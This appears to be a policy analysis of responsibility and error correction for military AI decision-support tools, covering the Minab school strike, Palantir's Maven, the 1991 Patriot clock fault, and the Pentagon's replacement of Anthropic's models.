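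The official who approves a system is also responsible, though less visibly than the commander. If tests show that a detector fails on farmland, that official should restrict its use there and tell users why. A commander who uses it on farmland anyway must then answer for ignoring a clear warning. If the official gave no warning, the official bears more of the responsibility, even though someone else approved the strike.

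### Palantir and the limits of vendor liability

In its reply about Minab, Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data, that it is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The first claim is the strongest, because the US military owned the target record and Palantir could not be expected to know what stood on every site in Iran.

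The claim about identifying deficiencies depends partly on contracts that are not public. Two people familiar with them told the Los Angeles Times that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data that goes into Maven. They added that users often come to see a tool's role differently from how it is defined in the contract. Because the government's responsibility is described as primary, not sole, Palantir may still have some duties, such as displaying a record's date correctly or warning about a known weakness in the software.

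Former senior military officials now working for Palantir help keep Maven running, some of them in Centcom's headquarters. If they knew that staff were relying on Maven to find old intelligence and that it did not do this reliably, Palantir would have had good reason to warn Centcom. No published evidence shows that they knew. After the strike, Palantir added tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets, according to a person familiar with the work. The change suggests that software could help, but it does not prove that the earlier version broke the contract. American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

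A lawsuit would face further obstacles. The US government-contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine who drowned when he could not escape from a crashed helicopter. It can protect a supplier from a claim over a design defect if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met those specifications
- the supplier warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

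This test works better for a helicopter hatch than for a learned model. The government can approve a drawing of a hatch, but it may buy a commercial language model without specifying how it works. If the contract sets no accuracy rate for a task, it is hard to decide whether the model met its specification. The duty to warn is easier to apply if investigators can find out what the vendor knew.

Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims, relying on legal protections for combat operations. Later courts have disagreed about how far such protections extend, especially when a contractor breaks its instructions. The case is still an unfavorable precedent for the Minab families because, like theirs, it involved foreign civilians, a combat decision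 and a system that supplied information to the people who fired.

There is a fair argument that a company that cannot see the intelligence or the outcome of a strike should not have to guarantee either, and unlimited liability could deter vendors from supplying the military. But a clause that makes the government responsible for the data affects only what the government and the vendor owe each other, not what the United States owes civilians. The Pentagon should have made sure that someone did the age check before it relied on the data.

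### The UN finding on Minab

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. It found no evidence that the school was being used for military purposes. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts thought the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the compound next door.

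The mission considered the failure to verify the target worse than ordinary negligence. In its view, the US knew there was a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The reported warnings about old intelligence could support that conclusion. The case for recklessness would be strong if the approving commander opened a warning about this building and dismissed it, but weaker if the commander saw only a general notice that some Iranian records were old.

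Reuters also reports that, according to the mission, the US had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. The Bloomberg accounts do not mention this. Both accounts could be right, since new intelligence about a person might have raised the priority of an old entry. But that would change who was responsible for the error. Staff who had recently studied the site because of the commander would have had another chance to notice the school, and another source to check.

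The word "indiscriminate" may also be open to challenge, because it often describes an attack without a specific military target, whereas the planners at Minab appear to have chosen a specific building they believed was military. The mission's argument rests on their failure to establish that it was. A criminal court would have to decide whether that conduct fits the offence and then whether the evidence proves an individual's state of mind.

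The White House said the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, produces "unserious nonsense". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and pointed to the US withdrawal from the council. Neither reply, as reported, explains how American forces verified the building. In June President Trump had said that nobody attacked the school on purpose, which may be true but does not answer an allegation of recklessness.

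The UN mission's standard of proof, reasonable grounds to believe, is lower than the standard for a conviction. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission's report is not binding and that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. It also cannot force the Pentagon to hand over its logs. The United States could answer much of the criticism by publishing who reviewed the target, what they saw and when the intelligence was last checked.

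### Do these systems leave a responsibility gap?

Philosophers such as Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow have argued that machines that learn or act independently can leave a responsibility gap, because the programmer could not predict what the machine would do, the user could not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. If nobody acted wrongly, it may be unfair to blame anyone.

The argument is weaker for decision-support systems, because a person still decides whether to attack. The ICRC maintains that people cannot transfer responsibility for legal judgements to software. Even when a user cannot predict a particular error, the people who chose to field the system, those who decided how much testing was enough, and the commander who chose to rely on it can each answer for their choice. Using a tool to select targets may itself be the mistake if the tool is too opaque for anyone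 to check.

The best argument that a responsibility gap exists applies even when the machine is not fully autonomous. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe agency as distributed between people and machines. Suppose a vendor documents its model properly, a tester finds no serious errors, an analyst follows the procedure, and a commander relies on all three when ordering a strike. An unusual combination of inputs can still lead the strike to kill civilians. Blaming one of these people just because someone died would be unfair, and criminal law is right to require more than a death.

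State responsibility can fill part of that gap, since a state may owe compensation even when no individual deserves prison. It does less for people who want to know who made the decision. It also does not cover strikes in which every precaution was reasonable and the state therefore broke no law, although a government can still choose to pay the families.

The published evidence on Minab suggests that several people might have to answer for specific acts or omissions. People noticed changes at the site, an agency was responsible for the record, and commanders could have required vetting. The larger problem is that secrecy prevents outsiders from linking those acts or omissions to named officers, and the government that holds the evidence has an interest in limiting what it releases. The ICRC warns that the way people interact with decision-support systems can make individual criminal responsibility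 harder to enforce, which is a narrower claim than saying nobody is responsible.

### Does the nearest operator take the blame?

The term "moral crumple zone", which Bellotti applies to supervisors of machines, comes from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside it, she argues, the nearest operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame, despite having had little control. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much attention went to the pilots and less to how automation had shaped their skills and what they could see.

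American military cases only partly fit this pattern. After Kunduz, Centcom disciplined 16 people at different levels. After Kabul and the Vincennes shootdown, nobody received lasting formal punishment for the decision to fire. In these cases the institution often took the blame instead of an operator, perhaps because military investigators understood how confusing the events were. Commanders also have reasons to protect the people who carried out their orders.

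But people can be blamed without being punished. The Völkerrechtsblog article describes an internal account of Minab that ruled out the technology as the cause and called the misidentification a common human error in wartime. That description may be accurate about the database, but it can also divert attention from the officials who chose the software, set the schedule and cut the review staff.

A good reply to Elish is that operators sometimes have the information and authority to prevent harm, and excusing them because a system is complex would remove a useful reason to take care. The Kunduz crew had coordinates that pointed to another building and saw no fighting at the hospital, so they bear some responsibility even though their equipment had failed earlier. By contrast, a Tomahawk crew that received the Minab coordinates had no view of the school and probably no practical way to discover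 the mistake.

For each person involved, investigators can establish what that person saw, what else they could have checked, how long they had and whether they could stop the strike. If an operator had only 20 seconds and the system's own file, investigators should then examine the role of whoever set that limit. A commander who says a superior set the schedule should be able to produce the order, so that investigators can question that superior.

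## Correcting the system and everything built on the error

Even after someone has been found responsible for an error, it remains in the database and in the target lists it was copied to. Correcting it takes five steps, shown here with the detector that mistakes combine harvesters for howitzers.

1. Contain. Warn users, and restrict or suspend whatever is producing the error. The command tells every unit to check howitzer labels in farmland by eye and holds any strike that depends on one.
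2. Repair. Fix the faulty part, which may be a record, a rule, a model or a display. Here, engineers retrain the detector.
3. Retest. Confirm that the repair works and has not broken something else.
4. Distribute. Get the repair to every workstation that runs the faulty version, and confirm that it is in use there.
5. Recall. Find the outputs that relied on the error, then withdraw or redo them.

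Recall usually takes longest, so staff should start it during containment. Improving the detector will not remove a false howitzer from tomorrow's strike list, and removing it is more urgent than preventing labeling errors the detector might make next week.

### One corrected record and its copies

An analyst takes a minute to change a database entry from "military fuel store" to "bakery", but the old entry has already reached eight other places.

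| Where the old entry went | How staff can find it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A regional database that copies the main one | The transfer log | Check that the new entry has arrived |
| A target file | The building's reference number | Withdraw the file and tell everyone who approved it |
| A target list in the planning software | The reference number | Remove the building |
| A copy of that list in a spreadsheet | Asking who saved one | Delete or replace the copy |
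| A strike plan for a barracks 60 metres away | A search for plans with the bakery inside the blast area | Redo the estimate of civilian harm |
| A language model's summary for the commander | The log of documents the model retrieved | Send a corrected summary |
| An ally's target list | The record of what the command shared | Tell the ally and ask for confirmation |
| A detector's training images | The list of sources for the labels | Correct the label and consider retraining |

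The barracks plan is easy to miss because the bakery is not its target. The planners assumed the bakery next door held fuel and no civilians, so their estimate of civilian harm is too low. A search for the bakery's reference number will not find the plan unless the software recorded which neighbouring buildings went into the estimate.

If staff have a 90 per cent chance of finding each of the eight copies, and the chances are independent, they will find all eight only 43 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding all eight, they would need an almost 99 per cent chance of finding each one.

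Software can do much of this search if every product stores the reference number and version of each record behind it. One query then finds everything based on the old entry, a second finds everything based on those products, and so on until nothing new turns up. US target entries already have a reference number, but the link is lost when people paste a line into a slide or spreadsheet. Expiry dates give some protection against those copies. If every target list expires after 72 hours and staff have to rebuild it from the current database, a forgotten spreadsheet stays in use for three days at most. A strike could happen in that time, so staff still have to send a warning the day they find the error.

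Staff should also look for other records with the same fault. If the army left the fuel store, it may have left other buildings in the town. After Minab, the equivalent search would cover every building on land that once belonged to an Iranian base.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire because a rounding error had made its radar search the wrong area. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) shows that the Army had received evidence of the fault two weeks earlier and had already written a correction.

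When Patriot's radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where a Scud would be next from the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. It then examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer treated it as a Scud.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds. In binary, one tenth has no exact form, just as one third has none in decimals. Patriot's computer kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tenth. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths of a second, and

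3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances match a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as roughly 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 metres per second, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres. Either speed leads to the same conclusion, because Patriot lost a Scud once the range gate had moved by half, which took about 20 hours at either speed, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

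Patriot's designers built it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, where they expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed where they were and ran for days.

The Americans might have found the fault if they had recorded how their batteries performed. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against portable ones because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used recorders, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama and showed that the range gate had moved by 20 per cent after eight hours.

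Because the shift grows in proportion to time, a 20 per cent shift after eight hours means a 50 per cent shift after 20. Army officials did not do this calculation. They thought Israel's use was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They still changed the software and released the new version on 16 February.

On 21 February the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. It did not specify how many hours counted as "very long", because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

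Restarting the system was a temporary remedy that did not have to be transported to the battery. It took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres and taken the system offline for at most four and a half minutes a day. GAO does not mention any instruction to do this in the message of 21 February. An instruction to restart at least every eight hours would have been more useful to the crew than an accurate description of the fault. Regular restarts would not have guaranteed an interception, but the battery could have tracked the missile and fired.

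The Army repaired the software in five days and took another ten to deliver it. The fatal weakness was in containing the error, because the officials who had the evidence never gave crews an instruction they could follow.

### Why a learned model is harder to repair

GAO checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations for longer running times. This is possible with ordinary code because an engineer can find the faulty step, change it and work out what the new version should produce. The change can cause new faults, but the engineer can usually see which other parts of the program use that step.

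A learned detector has no single step that makes it mistake harvesters for howitzers. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout the model, including those it uses to recognise everything else. Engineers could, for example, add several hundred pictures of harvesters with their unloading pipes swung out, retrain the model and test the old and new versions on 1,000 new images.

| Test images | Old model correct | Retrained model correct |
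|---|---|---|
| 100 harvesters | 60 | 95 |
| 100 howitzers | 92 | 81 |
| 800 other objects | 760 | 764 |
| All 1,000 | 912 | 940 |

The retrained model makes far fewer mistakes with harvesters, and its overall accuracy rises from 91 to 94 per cent. But it now misses 19 of the 100 howitzers instead of 8, because it too often classifies a long tube as an unloading pipe. The howitzers it misses may kill soldiers.

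Regression tests check for this kind of damage by repeating old tests after every change. Each category needs its own limit, so that a gain on harvesters cannot hide a loss on howitzers. The images from each past error should go into the test set permanently and stay out of the training data.

The next step is a staged release. At first the new model runs alongside the old one on the same live images, but users see only the old model's labels. If the two models disagree on 300 of 10,000 images, testers can find out which is more accurate by checking only those 300. Both models give the same labels on the other 9,700, so this comparison will not reveal any errors they share there. One brigade can then use the new model for a few weeks before the others receive it.

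If the new model does badly in the field, the command can roll back to an earlier version known to work. This works only if somebody has kept the old model, its settings and the software around it, and has checked that the model can still read the current data. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers may withdraw old versions, so the contract has to require the vendor to keep them. Rollback also brings back the old model's faults, so in this example the brigade would again need its warning about howitzers in farmland. Rollback does not withdraw any labels that the new model has already produced.

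### Who is able to make the fix

To repair a fault, someone must be able to see it, have the legal right to change the faulty part and get approval to install the change. Different organisations often control these steps. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that in March 2026 Feinberg moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, and gave future contracting with Palantir to the Army. Palantir writes the software, another company supplies the language model, and the Defense Intelligence Agency manages the main target database. If Maven shows a wrong summary of an old record, five organisations may be involved in the repair, and each may reasonably expect another to start it.

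Palantir has staff with security clearances at Centcom's headquarters who can examine a fault on site. A language-model company may have nobody there, and its engineers would then have to work from a description of the fault.

The right to change software depends on the contract. A vendor that owns the code and its documentation can insist on doing every repair itself, at its own price and speed. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that both versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would shift some of this control to the government. Both would make "government purpose rights" the default, allowing the government to use and modify technical material, or give it to another contractor for government work, but not to exploit it commercially.

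| Subject | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Government purpose rights | All technical data, software and software documentation, including under subcontracts, unless otherwise proven (section 861) | Noncommercial products and services only (section 804) |
| Reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works | Allowed for more than preventing obsolescence (section 863) | A similar provision (section 832) |
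| Disputes over ownership | A voluntary ombudsman (section 862) | No equivalent listed |
| Long-term software support | Changes to the existing framework (section 865) | No equivalent listed |

The limit in the Senate version matters a great deal because the Pentagon buys its language models as commercial products. Even the House wording does not clearly cover a model's weights or training images, and without those the right to modify a detector is of little use. The provisions would be more useful for repairing displays, connections between systems and written rules. They would make no difference to an outdated target record, because the government already owns it.

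Supporters of these "right to repair" measures expect lower costs and quicker repairs in the field, while manufacturers fear for their intellectual property (D'Urso, 2026, *FY27 NDAA Advances with New A-10 Oversight, C-UAS and Right-to-Repair Amendments*). Safety is also an argument for some central control. If ten brigades each adjust their own copy of a detector, the Pentagon has ten different detectors, and the original test results no longer apply to any of them.

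Security officials then have to approve the changed software before it runs on a classified network, and the known fault remains until they do. They could shorten the wait by approving certain changes in advance, such as a return to the previous version, a warning banner or a switch that hides one unreliable label. None of these brings in new code from outside during an emergency.

### Replacing Anthropic's models

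In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove a language model from working systems during a war. The cause was a contract dispute, not a fault in the model, but the removal is a useful guide to how quickly the department could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded that it be available for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month limit for removing its products.

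Removing Anthropic's products took the Pentagon longer than planned. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a memo of 6 March in which Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, allowed 180 days. A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using the products, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement. By then a federal appeals court in Washington had upheld the designation, while a judge in California had ruled for Anthropic against wider federal restrictions (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

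Part of the difficulty was finding out where the model was in use. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to report every use of Anthropic's products. Breaking Defense points out that software companies build on one another's products, so a user may not know which model an application relies on. After a safety fault, the list of reported uses would also determine who received a warning.

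Accounts also conflict on when Maven stopped using Anthropic's models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that Maven had moved off them "months ago" and that about 90 per cent of all classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the military was still using it in the last days before the October statement, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Palantir may have changed the main model months earlier while some users kept older workflows. If so, an official who believed the change was complete could have missed those users when sending a safety warning.

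The published evidence about the replacements mostly concerns users' preferences. Bloomberg reported that in March the Pentagon began testing which models 25 "power users" favoured (The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026)). Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. An IT contractor quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) had found in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The two remarks could each be true of a different version of Grok, and neither gives an error rate. Users can judge speed and convenience well, but they may not notice when a fluent summary omits the most important sentence in a file.

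Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's AI had had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). His company had done much of the work of replacing it, and outsiders cannot check his claim without results from before and after the change. Military Times reported that in the spring, staff had done some of Claude's tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel.

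Testing a new language model on its own is not enough, because people and other software have adapted to the old one. Maven used prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool, and one source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software (CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*).

| What was adapted to the old model | What could go wrong with the new one | What to test |
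|---|---|---|
| Prompts | It treats "possible depot" as a confirmed depot | The same archived questions on both models, many times each, against checked answers |
| Links to other software | It writes coordinates in a different order | The whole sequence, from request to map |
| Summaries | It leaves out different facts | Files with important facts planted on different pages |
| Users' habits | Staff look for the old model's mistakes | Planted errors, with the staff who will use it |

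Users' habits also have to change when a new model replaces the old one, which is easy to overlook. Lauren Kahn, who led the study of West Point cadets, told Scientific American that she worried about a somewhat higher risk of automation bias early in the changeover from Claude. People will still be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones, and those who know Claude best will have the most to relearn.

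The amount of testing should depend on what the model does. If it only drafts travel forms, a short trial is enough. If it summarises target files, the Pentagon should repeat all four kinds of test, even when the vendor calls the change a minor update. Joe Saunders, the head of a government security contractor, estimated that certifying a new system to replace an old one could take 12 to 18 months (Military Times). Replacing one component of Maven may take less time. Certification for a classified network is mainly about security, so a certified model can still write misleading summaries.

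### Maven's new checks after Minab

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work, speaking anonymously, told the Los Angeles Times that this had "already caught some anomalies". No other information about the results is public, including how many anomalies the functions caught, how many targets they checked and how many errors they missed.

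A check of this kind could have helped at Minab if it had used sources outside the targeting databases. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a proposal to check automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. Comparing military records only with one another would not expose an error they all shared.

An independent test would need target records whose accuracy someone had checked without using Maven or the databases behind it. Testers could take several thousand records of buildings in countries they can visit, deliberately make some of them out of date, and run the checks without telling Palantir which ones they had changed. They should include the Minab record as it stood on 27 February 2026, but success on that record would prove little because the developers had it in mind when they built the functions.

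The results could show whether the checks work and whether they save time. For example, if 100 of 5,000 records are wrong, and the software flags 90 of those and a tenth of the 4,900 correct ones, analysts have 580 records to examine. At 20 a day, that takes 29 working days, compared with 250 for the whole set. Ten wrong records would remain among the 4,420 unflagged ones, so staff should still sample those and never treat the absence of a flag as approval.

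Some Centcom staff reportedly relied on Maven to catch old intelligence before it had these functions, and they may now rely on it more. The Pentagon therefore needs to tell users exactly what the functions check and name the official who is responsible for what they miss.

Analysts also have to resolve the flags. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, called targeting a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. If a headquarters has too few analysts to examine 580 records before an attack, better software will flag more doubts than they can resolve.

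### When to suspend a system and when to bring it back

A commander often has to decide whether to suspend a tool before anyone knows what is wrong with it. For software that proposes targets, the case for stopping at once is strong if any of these is true:

- the error could lead to a strike on civilians or a protected place
- users cannot recognise the error from what is on their screens
- nobody can say which outputs it affects.

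If the fault appears only in known conditions, the commander can forbid using the system in those conditions. If users can see the error and correct it themselves, a warning may be enough.

Suspending a system also has drawbacks, because people have to do its work some other way. Suppose a detector has 1,000 objects to label in a day, 300 in farmland and 700 in desert. It mislabels 12 per cent of the objects in farmland and 3 per cent of those in desert. Analysts working by hand mislabel 7 per cent in both.

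| Decision | Wrong labels in farmland | Wrong labels in desert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the tool everywhere | 36 | 21 | 57 |
| Suspend it everywhere | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Suspend it in farmland only | 21 | 21 | 42 |

Complete suspension gives the worst result here, even though the tool has a serious fault. It may also be impossible. If the analysts can label only 400 objects a day, they can cover the farmland, but a full suspension would leave 600 objects without a label. Those 600 can wait if they are possible targets for a planned attack, but if they may be rocket launchers about to fire, people could be killed during the delay. At Dhahran, if the commander had shut down the battery for days until the new software came, it would have provided no protection during that time, while a 90-second restart would have removed most of the fault at very little risk.

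The order against Anthropic had an exception based on similar reasoning. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, kept using the company's Mythos model. Senior NSA officials argued that losing it would make it far harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They may well be right, but they were also the people who would have lost the tool. If a model has a safety fault, an official outside the agency should approve any such exception, limit it to named tasks and set an end date.

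Bringing a tool back should require more evidence than suspending it. Reasonable conditions are:

- engineers have found the cause, or the software now blocks use in the conditions where the fault appears
- the repaired version handles the failed cases and passes its regression tests
- it also passes on fresh cases of the same kind
- staff have withdrawn or rechecked the outputs that relied on the error
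- users know what has changed, and an earlier version is ready in case the repair fails
- someone who is not responsible for the pace of strikes has agreed.

The number of fresh cases should increase with the risk. A detector that makes no mistakes on 100 new farmland images could still be wrong about 3 per cent of the time there, the same as its error rate in the desert. For a tool that identifies buildings to bomb, a commander might want several times as many images.

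If these conditions take a year to meet, commanders will avoid suspending anything. A unit should be able to stop a tool on its own authority, the programme office should review that decision within two days, and testers should have the regression tests ready in advance. The headquarters also needs to know how well it works without the tool. It can get its own figures for the table by switching the tool off for a day during an exercise, giving its analysts cases with known answers and counting their mistakes.
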